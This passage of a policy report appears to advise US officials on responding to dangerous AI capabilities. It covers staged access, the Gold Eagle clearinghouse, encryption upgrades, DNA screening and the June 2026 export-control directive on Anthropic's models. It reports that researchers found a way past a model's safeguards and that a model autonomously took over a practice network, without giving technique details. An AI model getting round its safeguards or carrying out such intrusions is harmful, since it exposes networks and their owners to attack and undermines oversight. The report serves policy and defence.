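| Finding | What the model did, in which version, with what help, and how older models compared | With safeguards off and no human help, the model took over an up-to-date practice network in 11 of 30 attempts. The best public model did so in 1 of 30 |
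| Confidence | The probability that the reported capability is real, a range, and the main reasons for doubt | About 67%, or 50% to 89% depending on the starting estimate. Testers used one network with no human defenders |
| Options | Each choice, including doing nothing, with its cost, its benefit, and the agency and legal power it needs | Do nothing; warn software makers and ask for a two-week delay; also limit the model to vetted organisations, which needs the developer's consent or an order under existing law |
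| Dissent | Who disagrees, why, and what evidence would change their minds | Treasury expects $20bn of harm and wanted the restriction before the test. Commerce expects a rival to release a similar model within two months, and thinks that the restriction would prevent little |
| Review date | A date on which the measure ends unless a named official renews it | 30 days after signature. The National Cyber Director decides on renewal |
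| Condition for lifting | A fact that both the government and the developer can check | Makers of the affected software have issued repairs, and nine in ten of the largest operators have installed them |

The finding and the confidence need separate lines because readers easily confuse them. In the example, the model succeeded in 37% of its attempts, while 67% is the probability that it could break into real company networks as the report claimed.

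Dissenting agencies should write their own entries in the memo, since the winning side has little reason to present their argument well. The memo should also set a specific condition for lifting the restriction. If it requires only that "the risk is acceptable", the developer won't know what to fix, and an official who fears blame can keep the restriction in place indefinitely. Where secrecy allows, the developer should see the finding before anyone signs, because it may know that the testers used the wrong version of the model or misread a log.

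## Protective measures that leave the model available

Most of the options in a decision memo leave the model in use and protect what an attacker would target. These options suit capabilities that defenders also need or that rival models will soon have anyway. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Measure | Who acts | How it reduces harm | How long it takes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
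| Staged access | The developer, sometimes with government advice | Defenders repair flaws before attackers have an equally good model | Weeks to months | Organisations outside the group get no head start, and a partner may let someone in |
| Vulnerability clearinghouse | Treasury, CISA and private companies | Engineers check reports of flaws and send the worst to people who can repair them | Days for an urgent flaw, months if reports pile up | Nobody has to take part or repair anything |
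| CISA directive | CISA orders, and civilian federal agencies carry out the work | Agencies close known holes in their networks | Three days for the worst flaws | It does not bind companies or states |
| Replacing encryption | NIST, NSA and every owner of a system | Data sent after the change stays secret for longer | Years | It cannot protect data that spies have already copied |
| Screening DNA orders | Gene-synthesis companies | Attackers find it harder to obtain genetic material | Minutes to days for each order | Buyers can look for a company that does not screen |
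| Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures | Health and Human Services, states and drug companies | Fewer people fall ill after an attack | Days for a warning, months or years for a new vaccine | Help may arrive after the disease has spread |
| Negotiated safeguards | The developer, at officials' request | Fewer users can reach the dangerous capability | Hours to weeks | Users find new ways around them, and promises are hard to enforce |

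### Staged access and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, but not to the general public. These organisations could use the model to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. OpenAI has a similar group called Daybreak.

Anthropic chose the partners, so government agencies mostly had to react. UK AISI tested the model that month. US intelligence agencies ran tests with Anthropic under Glasswing, according to the official who later spoke to AP. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reports that Kevin Warsh, then the nominee to chair the Federal Reserve, told senators the central bank needed to be proactive about cyber risks from AI. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered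 vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026).

Defenders' head start can be short. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step practice attack in UK AISI's tests as often as the April version of Mythos Preview. If a developer withholds its model for six months but a rival sells an equally capable one after two, defenders get only two months.

Garg, Chernow and two other Comcast employees argue in an essay for Aspen Digital that developers should not decide alone who gets early access. No developer knows all the software that power grids, factories and telephone networks depend on, so a developer choosing alone may leave whole sectors unprotected. An excluded company can't tell whether the developer based its choice on risk or personal connections, and may lose customers to a competitor that got access.

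Employees of Comcast, which runs communications networks, want public rules on who is eligible for access to the model, what partners must do in return, which groups get access first, who coordinates the process, and what happens to a partner that misuses the model. Comcast might gain access under such rules, but its employees are right that a developer choosing partners privately will miss things.

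Wider access also carries a risk, because any partner might let an outsider use the model. If each partner had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be about 40% with 50 partners and 87% with 200.

A sensible rule would therefore give priority to organisations that can repair widely used software. The maker of an operating system can protect millions of customers with one repair. A rural hospital mostly runs software made by others, so it can do little about a flaw except wait for the repair or disconnect the affected machines.

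The Federal Register text of Executive Order 14409 directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools and services, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Many of these organisations have few security staff, so they would probably gain more from a service that scans their networks for them than from the model itself. The order allows CISA to offer either.

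### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after that deadline. A senior official told reporters that it is meant to keep organisations from duplicating work on the same flaw, and to have government and industry engineers rank and fix the worst ones (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

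Gold Eagle is operating, at least as a place to send reports. The White House (2026) announced at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in and ranking flaws. In August, CISA and the Treasury added software that checks reports and removes duplicates. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), reports that qualify for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE, an existing platform for privately telling software makers about flaws. Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center handles the cases.

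It is much harder to tell whether Gold Eagle gets flaws repaired. The launch announcement contained no figures for reports or repairs. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government should establish a baseline immediately or nobody would know whether the programme had helped. The White House has not named the companies taking part, though Anthropic has said it would take part.

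Moussouris thinks a clearinghouse could be valuable if it validated reports before they reached software maintainers and told everyone affected about fixes. But she warned that the CERT Coordination Center lacked the analysts for a programme this large, so reports could wait for weeks or months. The White House described Gold Eagle as using the government's existing resources, which suggests it came with little new money.

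Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as mainly a coordination mechanism. Researchers can also report flaws directly to the software maker, which will often be quicker. Dan Lorenc of the software security company Chainguard expects people to use Gold Eagle mainly when a flaw needs national coordination.

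Industry has set up its own alternatives. The Linux Foundation's Akrites has support from Anthropic and Microsoft, and Chainguard runs Athena with companies such as Cisco and JPMorgan Chase. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI security company Corridor, thinks such private efforts make Gold Eagle unnecessary and that the government should rebuild CISA's staff instead. Companies with such programmes have an interest in keeping the government's role small, but Stamos has a point about CISA, which already had the legal mandate and contacts the Treasury lacks.

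A central store of unrepaired flaws is also an attractive target. Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked* reports that hackers got into some systems at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a Treasury bureau, in the autumn. The breach shows that attackers are interested in the agencies involved, though it is not evidence that VINCE, a separate system, is insecure. Gold Eagle should keep only the details needed to repair each flaw and delete them once the repair is released.

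Legal protection for companies that share information may be another weak point. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warned in July that the main protections, under a 2015 law, were authorised only until 30 September 2026. Officials should check whether those protections still apply before asking a company for sensitive data.

### CISA's three-day deadline

CISA has more power over civilian federal agencies. On 10 June it issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells them to repair the most dangerous flaws first and leave minor ones until later, according to its own bulletin (CISA (2026) published it the same day). Agencies have to ask four questions about each flaw:

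- Can anyone reach the affected system from the internet?
- Are attackers known to be using the flaw already?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Would the attack give partial or total control of the system?

According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, an agency has three days to repair a flaw that meets all four criteria and must check whether anyone has already broken in. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that three criteria are enough for the three-day deadline, so agencies should check the directive itself. Earlier deadlines averaged two to three weeks.

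The directive should create less work than its short deadline suggests. CISA examined the flaws at one agency and found that 1% would need repair within three days, while more than 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. But one agency is a small sample, and Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubted that the more than 100 agencies could all meet a three-day deadline.

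Agencies had until 7 December to start meeting these times. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, set the same date for cloud companies to adopt matching rules. The directive may therefore affect some private companies through their government contracts, although CISA cannot apply it to them directly.

CISA was already using these orders before December. On 27 October, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that agencies had two days left to deal with PHP flaws that attackers were exploiting. Work on PHP flaws caused the NSA network outage described earlier, so even a short deadline should leave time to test the repair on a spare system.

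Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) notes that the guidance does not cover flaws that have no fix yet, or flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them. A new flaw found by an AI model could easily be either kind. An affected agency would then have to disconnect the system, block the traffic that the attack needs, or accept the risk until the maker issues a fix.

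### Why finding more flaws may not help

A model can find flaws much faster than people can repair them. A team that can repair 60 flaws a month can keep up with 50 reports a month. If a new model raises that to 500 a month, the team will have 1,320 reports waiting after three months. If it handles them in order of arrival, a serious flaw reported that day will wait 22 months.

Sorting flaws is therefore more useful to this team than finding more of them. If five of each month's 500 flaws are dangerous and the team can recognise them, it can repair those five within days and safely leave many of the others. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" in August, according to the legal alert *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. A clearinghouse that reports more flaws without sorting them would make the team's job harder.

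Bad reports also take up time. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) describes open-source projects, many of them run by volunteers, as the worst affected. One experienced researcher complained that some programmes could no longer distinguish him from people with no credibility. American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* reports that AI-found flaws have overwhelmed the global database that security teams use to identify flaws. Lorenc thinks skilled users of Mythos and similar models have since become much better at rejecting false reports, so this problem may ease sooner than the shortage of people to fix flaws.

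Owners also have to install the repairs. CyberScoop reports that Verizon found organisations fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as exploited in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and took a median of 43 days to do so. In March 2026, the security company Mandiant reported that a repair became available, on average, seven days after an attack method appeared. At that average, an organisation that installed the repair three days after its release would have been open to attack for about ten days.

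Publishing a software fix can increase the danger for owners who are slow to install it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. They can now use AI to do this and build an attack within minutes. Officials should ask software makers to warn their largest users before publishing a fix, and should count fixes installed instead of flaws found.

Finding a flaw that an attacker would otherwise have found first helps even without a repair, because the owner can watch the system more closely or disconnect it. The case for searching for more flaws is strongest when attackers have a similar model and the system's maker has people ready to fix the flaws.

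### The December 2026 cryptography case

Before December 2026, AI companies privately disclosed discoveries about cryptography already in use to the US government. Repairs were especially slow and expensive in these cases. The government had to get organisations to protect themselves without revealing to attackers what the companies had found.

The public-key encryption in wide use today depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful amount of time. RSA, for example, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. A large enough quantum computer could solve these problems, so NIST has published standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses problems that researchers believe are hard for quantum computers too.

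The US government was already changing over. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, which gave agencies until 2035 to finish. In their most important systems, they must protect the exchange of encryption keys by 2030 and digital signatures by 2031 (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Google had brought its own recommended deadline forward to 2029.

NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued their joint statement on 2 December, after assessing the discoveries with the companies and concluding that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". They expected criminals and hostile states to get similar AI capabilities, and wanted organisations to upgrade faster. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the agencies gave no deadlines or technical requirements and did not name the affected systems.

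In its own warning of a "significant threat" the same day, NSA urged owners of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. Its guidance has several steps:

1. Find every place where a system uses encryption.
2. Remove methods that NSA does not approve for national security systems, including some that protect websites, software and cryptocurrencies.
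3. Move to the government's post-quantum standards.
4. Use a larger version of an established method, such as 3,072-bit RSA, where an upgrade is not yet possible.
5. Isolate and monitor systems that nobody can fix immediately.

The NSA did not claim that anyone had broken the methods on its list. The larger RSA key would make conventional attacks harder but would add little protection against a powerful quantum computer, so it is only a temporary measure.

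The two statements can both be true because spies can copy encrypted data now and read it later. In 2023, NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023) had already warned, with CISA and NIST, of this risk from quantum computers. A simple rule known as Mosca's inequality shows which data is in danger. An organisation has a problem if:

years the data must stay secret + years to replace the encryption > years until attackers can decrypt it

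The replacement time matters because spies can keep copying data until the new encryption is in place. The table applies the rule to three invented cases. It assumes that replacement takes five years, and that a discovery cuts the time until attackers can decrypt the data from 15 years to eight.

| Data | Must stay secret for | Total with replacement | If attackers need 15 years | If attackers need 8 years |
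|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for a company merger | 1 year | 6 years | Safe | Safe |
| Payment card details | 4 years | 9 years | Safe | At risk |
| Name of an intelligence source | 40 years | 45 years | At risk | At risk |

Nobody can read any of this data today, so neither column shows an immediate threat. But the discovery puts the card details at risk and leaves less time to protect the intelligence source. The NSA's warning was mainly for people who run military and intelligence networks, which often hold information that must stay secret for decades. The joint statement was for a much wider audience, including many people who handle data that is worthless within a year.

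New encryption can't protect messages that spies have already copied. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told CBS News that stolen data was now on an "even tighter clock". Agencies should work out which old messages an enemy may hold and prepare for the day it can read them, for example by moving a source to safety. An attacker who could forge a digital signature might also pass off harmful software as a genuine update. Equipment that accepts only one kind of signature may need replacing, so buyers should ask for hardware that can switch methods.

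The public evidence does not show how serious the discoveries are. NSA named neither the companies nor the methods at risk (Sabin, 2026, *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*). Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and called it "a big deal", according to La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Cloudflare joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in supporting the government's guidance. Their support makes it more likely that the discoveries are real, but outside cryptographers haven't seen the results and so cannot check them.

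NSA also had reasons to press for faster migration before these discoveries. On 1 October it announced new measures to protect national security systems from quantum computers (NSA, *News & Highlights*, 2026). It may have used the December news partly to hurry organisations that were already late. The advice would be sound even if the discoveries turned out to be minor, so those organisations should follow it.

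#### Anthropic's lattice research

Two days before the government's statements, Anthropic separately reported that its unreleased models had found a new theoretical attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. Before publishing, the company showed its work to the US government and to outside cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The group found that the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical.

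A US official said NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The official was anonymous, but NSA's guidance is consistent with this account, since it left the lattice standards unchanged and still told organisations to adopt them.

An organisation that confused the two and thought NSA was worried about lattices might delay its move to post-quantum encryption and keep using the older methods that NSA wants it to replace. Anthropic's result still gives some reason for caution about the new standards, and the company said the result lowered its "long-term confidence in structured lattices". Organisations should therefore adopt the standards but build systems that can switch to another method without new hardware.

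### Screening DNA orders

A biological report calls for defences outside the model as well. Most laboratories buy the DNA they need from companies that make it to order, so those companies can stop some attackers before any physical work begins. A company that screens an order typically works in four steps:

1. Software compares the requested sequence with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins.
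2. A scientist examines any match, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones.
3. Staff check the customer's identity, employer and reason for ordering.
4. The company ships the order, refuses it, or reports it to the FBI.

Customer checks are important because a sequence that is suitable for a vaccine laboratory may be alarming in an order from a private address. They can also catch a buyer whose sequence the software does not recognise. But a buyer using a fake company or a stolen university account may pass them.

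To avoid screening, an attacker can split an order among several companies, buy short pieces and join them, or make the DNA on a laboratory machine. AI design tools may also produce a sequence that works like a known toxin but looks different. If testers find that a model can suggest such sequences, officials should privately share examples with screening companies so the companies can update their software.

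Voluntary screening is also weaker than the number of participating companies suggests. Even if nine in ten suppliers screen, a determined attacker will look for one that doesn't. The large companies that already screen have reason to support a rule that covers every supplier, because they pay for checks that cheaper competitors avoid.

American screening rules have been unsettled since 2025. In 2023, the Department of Health and Human Services issued guidance that recommends screening by companies but does not require it. A 2024 White House framework required researchers with federal money to buy only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025, Executive Order 14292 gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 90 days to revise or replace that framework, but the deadline passed in August without a replacement.

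The July 2025 AI Action Plan called for federally funded institutions to use synthetic DNA suppliers with strong screening and customer checks, and for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. Screening still appears to depend on companies' own choices and on research grant conditions, which don't cover privately funded purchases. Officials responding to a report should ask the Office of Science and Technology Policy which screening policy is in force before assuming that any supplier must screen. Britain's 2024 screening guidance is also voluntary.

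### Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures

Disease surveillance helps if an attacker gets past every other barrier. Health departments look for unusual illnesses in hospital records, and laboratories test patients' samples and sewage for pathogens' genetic material. If cases double every four days, officials who notice an outbreak 12 days sooner will begin responding when there are one-eighth as many cases.

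States and local health departments do much of this work, with help from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, part of Health and Human Services. They can start extra searches of existing data within days, but setting up new sewage-testing sites takes weeks or longer. Tests designed for known diseases may miss a new one. Laboratories can instead read all the genetic material in a sample, which is slower and more expensive but does not require them to know what they are looking for.

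Medical countermeasures include vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests. If a report concerns a known pathogen, the US Department of Health and Human Services can check the national stockpile for these and order more within days, although manufacturers may need months to deliver. Developing a new vaccine takes longer. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic code.

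Officials therefore have to begin before they know whether a reported biological capability is real. They also have to avoid revealing to attackers which pathogen worries them, as a sudden order for one unusual vaccine might. Good masks and better ventilation don't reveal this, because they work against many airborne diseases. They are also useful even if no attack comes.

### Negotiated safeguards

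Officials can also ask the developer to make the dangerous capability harder to reach. The developer can block certain requests, check the identity of customers who need advanced cyber or biological help, watch for suspicious accounts, and keep records for investigators. It can change a filter within hours, but checking thousands of customers may take weeks.

CAISI would normally negotiate the technical details, with NSA advising on cyber attacks. A request should be specific enough for both sides to tell whether the developer has met it. "Improve biological safeguards" is too vague. A better request would name the model, the kind of prompt to block, the customers who may keep access and the deadline. It would also let CAISI try to get past the new filter before anyone relies on it.

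A filter that blocks all questions about writing attacks also blocks people who test their own company's security, and some of them may switch to a less careful developer. Identity checks let these testers keep working, but an attacker with stolen identity papers may also get through. Officials should ask developers for figures on how often their safeguards refuse legitimate requests and how often attackers evade them, since a developer can improve either figure by making the other worse.

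Developers sometimes agree to government requests because they expect something worse if they refuse. Gold reports that the White House's requests have been so inconsistent that AI companies have called for more predictable rules. Informal requests work quickly, but other companies may not learn of them, and a new official may not know what a developer promised their predecessor. Trump has already replaced National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, so agreements with that office should be in writing.

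### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page voluntary accord. Under it, companies that train and deploy advanced models undertake to have four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
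- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes problems

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that some of the companies were already taking similar measures or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of trusting companies so much after recent hacking incidents. His colleague Shri Narayanan saw the accord as a balance between regulation and room to innovate.

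On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for some of this work. CNA (2026) gives the details from a White House statement.

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from entering systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
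| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of independent board members to review compliance |

The dates make it easier to see whether companies are acting, but a company could meet all four and still have weak controls. An auditor hired by 31 December may not have examined a model by then. Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor.

The milestones cover less than the accord. None of the published dates concerns tests for biological weapons or for cyberattacks that a customer asks the model to carry out. The milestones also do not require companies to tell CAISI or NSA what their auditors find.

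Officials could close much of this gap by asking each company, before the January board meetings, to name a person who will take their calls about capability reports and to promise to send CAISI any audit finding that a model has crossed one of the company's own cyber or biological thresholds. Both would take little effort, and if a company refused, officials would learn how much they can rely on its cooperation in an emergency.

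## Legal powers to restrict a model

If a developer won't agree to safeguards, or officials think there is no time to negotiate them, the government needs legal authority to order restrictions. No US law grants a general power to take a dangerous AI model off the market, and Executive Order 14409 bars agencies from treating its testing scheme as such a power. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law instead, and two of Anthropic's models went offline worldwide for more than two weeks.

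### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

- 9 June: Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).
- 11 June: Amazon told senior officials in the evening that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The source for this date is a newsletter, keepingpacenews, in *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*.
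- 12 June: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to let foreign nationals use either model without a licence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the letter's arrival at 5:21 pm. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for every customer.
- 18 June: Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick what analysis officials had done before acting, reports Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*.
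- 23 June: Legion LegalTech, an American customer, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026).
- 26 June: Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 stayed offline.
- 30 June: Commerce lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after Anthropic had pulled them, by the count in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers got Fable 5 back the next day.

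Amazon's report almost certainly concerned only Fable 5's safeguards, though some accounts refer to those of both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) and *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) all describe the report as concerning Fable 5 alone. A bypass would also have mattered less for Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. Commerce may have restricted both because they share an underlying model, but it has not publicly explained its decision.

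It is harder to tell how serious the finding was. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports of fears that users could find unknown software flaws with the model and produce working attack code. On 12 June, Anthropic said it had seen the model identify only a few minor flaws that were already known. On 30 June, it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

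Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this result, but CAISI could have checked it quickly. Amazon had mixed interests because it is a large investor in Anthropic and also develops competing models.

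Lutnick and Anthropic have both described government testing, but in little detail. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic said CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published any results or confirmed that judgement.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the directive was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said CAISI was responsible for assessment, according to S&P Global (2026). But Transformer reported that CAISI's tests apparently had little influence on the decision. Outsiders therefore can't tell which test result, if any, Commerce relied on.

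Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future ones, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

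Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their research. The voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409 was meant to secure much of this. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow that scheme.

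### How using a model became an export

US export rules cover information as well as goods, so an engineer who emails a controlled design to Paris has exported it. If she shows the design to a French colleague in California, the rules treat that as an export to France, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The term covers the release of technology or source code to anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee. This is why the directive applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

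Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of export controls on a specific advanced AI model.

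The letter cited two authorities:

- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- A regulation allows Commerce to require a licence where an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The regulation fits the directive poorly because Lutnick applied the restriction to foreign nationals of every country. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

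The main legal question is whether someone who types a request and reads the reply has received the model's technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons to doubt that they have. The user never sees the model's weights or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology does not count as a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

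BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on a remote server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown.

Commerce could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on the first model's answers to a very large number of questions. Anthropic has itself accused foreign companies of doing this. Commerce could also argue, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested, that a particular answer could count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. That argument might justify blocking instructions for building a controlled weapon, but Lutnick restricted whole models, including their help with spreadsheets and essays.

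The objections to the directive's legal basis seem stronger than the arguments for it, but a company that ignores such a letter still takes a great risk. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A wilful violation of the 2018 Act can bring a fine of $1 million and, for an individual, 20 years in prison.

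Anthropic had almost no notice. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Commerce gave the company 90 minutes, while Anthropic said that the order took effect immediately. Once the letter had arrived, the company had three formal ways to respond:

1. It could apply for a licence. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review such applications, and Commerce's rules allow up to 90 days for a decision.
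2. It could appeal within Commerce. Export rules generally allow 45 days to appeal an administrative decision to the head of BIS, but the decision normally stays in force in the meantime. Here, Kessler would have had to overrule Lutnick, his own superior.
3. It could sue. The 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies, so Anthropic would have had to argue that Commerce exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

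Anthropic negotiated instead, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes intense, daily talks. The company had recently filed confidentially to go public, so it had a strong reason to prefer a quick settlement to a long case.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued, arguing that the order exceeded the 2018 Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which allows the government to argue that the court has nothing left to decide. No ruling on the directive's legality appears to be public, so if Commerce sent another company the same kind of letter, its legality would still be in doubt.

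### The case for speed and the objections

Anyone who learns a working bypass can use it at once. Commerce can send an is-informed letter within hours, because it does not need the other departments' approval. The letter is confidential, so it need not alert attackers to the bypass. Commerce can also withdraw the letter easily, as it did here. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

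Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. According to the security researcher Peter Girnus, a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it eventually (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Critics object first to the lack of evidence. Lutnick's letter did not describe the danger, and Anthropic said on 12 June that officials had given it only verbal evidence. The government might reply that it cannot put sensitive intelligence in a letter to a company, and that waiting for a full test could leave the public exposed. That is a good reason to keep some details secret at first, but Anthropic needed to know which behaviour to block, and Commerce could have sent it the technique in confidence that evening.

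The directive was also poorly matched to the risk. An American criminal could misuse Fable 5 as easily as a foreign spy could, but the directive did not bar American users. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. Anthropic objected that a narrow potential bypass should not lead to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

Lutnick did not order a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic chose to impose one, and Reddie notes that this decision may also have served a political purpose. But the directive covered the company's own foreign employees, and Anthropic had no quick way to check which other users it covered. Commerce could have started by asking Anthropic to block the reported technique within 24 hours and search its records for others who had used it. If Anthropic had refused, or the fix had failed, the case for a wider order would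 have been much stronger.

Allied governments and companies lost access without warning. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue that access to advanced models is becoming part of national cyber defence and that the June directive showed allies how easily the US government can take it away. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep other models in reserve.

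Export rules already allow exceptions for trusted countries, and Commerce could have written one into the letter. American officials could object that partners sometimes have weak security. Before June, they were worried about a South Korean telecommunications company to which Anthropic had given access to Mythos. They considered export controls but held off after Anthropic withdrew the company's access, Duncan reports. A risk at one foreign company is a reason to check partners individually, not to cut off UK AISI and every other ally.

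Critics also suspected that the administration had singled out Anthropic. The company was already in a public fight with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and rival models could apparently do the same things. The suspicion is hard to prove or dismiss because Commerce has not published a standard explaining why it restricted one developer and not another. According to S&P Global, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that policy increasingly came through private letters instead of rules that applied to everyone.

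A common scale for judging bypasses would help officials to treat companies alike. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on four points:

- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily an attacker can learn it

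On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first point, because weaker models could do the same, and probably on the second. A bypass that works for many kinds of attack would be far more serious. If officials use the scale to decide on restrictions, CAISI should do its own scoring, because companies have an interest in low scores.

### Other American powers

The table compares the powers that officials might consider if a developer refused to act. The speeds are rough estimates.

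| Power | Trigger | Speed | Reach | Main legal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter (Commerce) | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence, or an emerging technology essential to security | Hours | Foreign nationals anywhere | Whether using a model remotely is an export |
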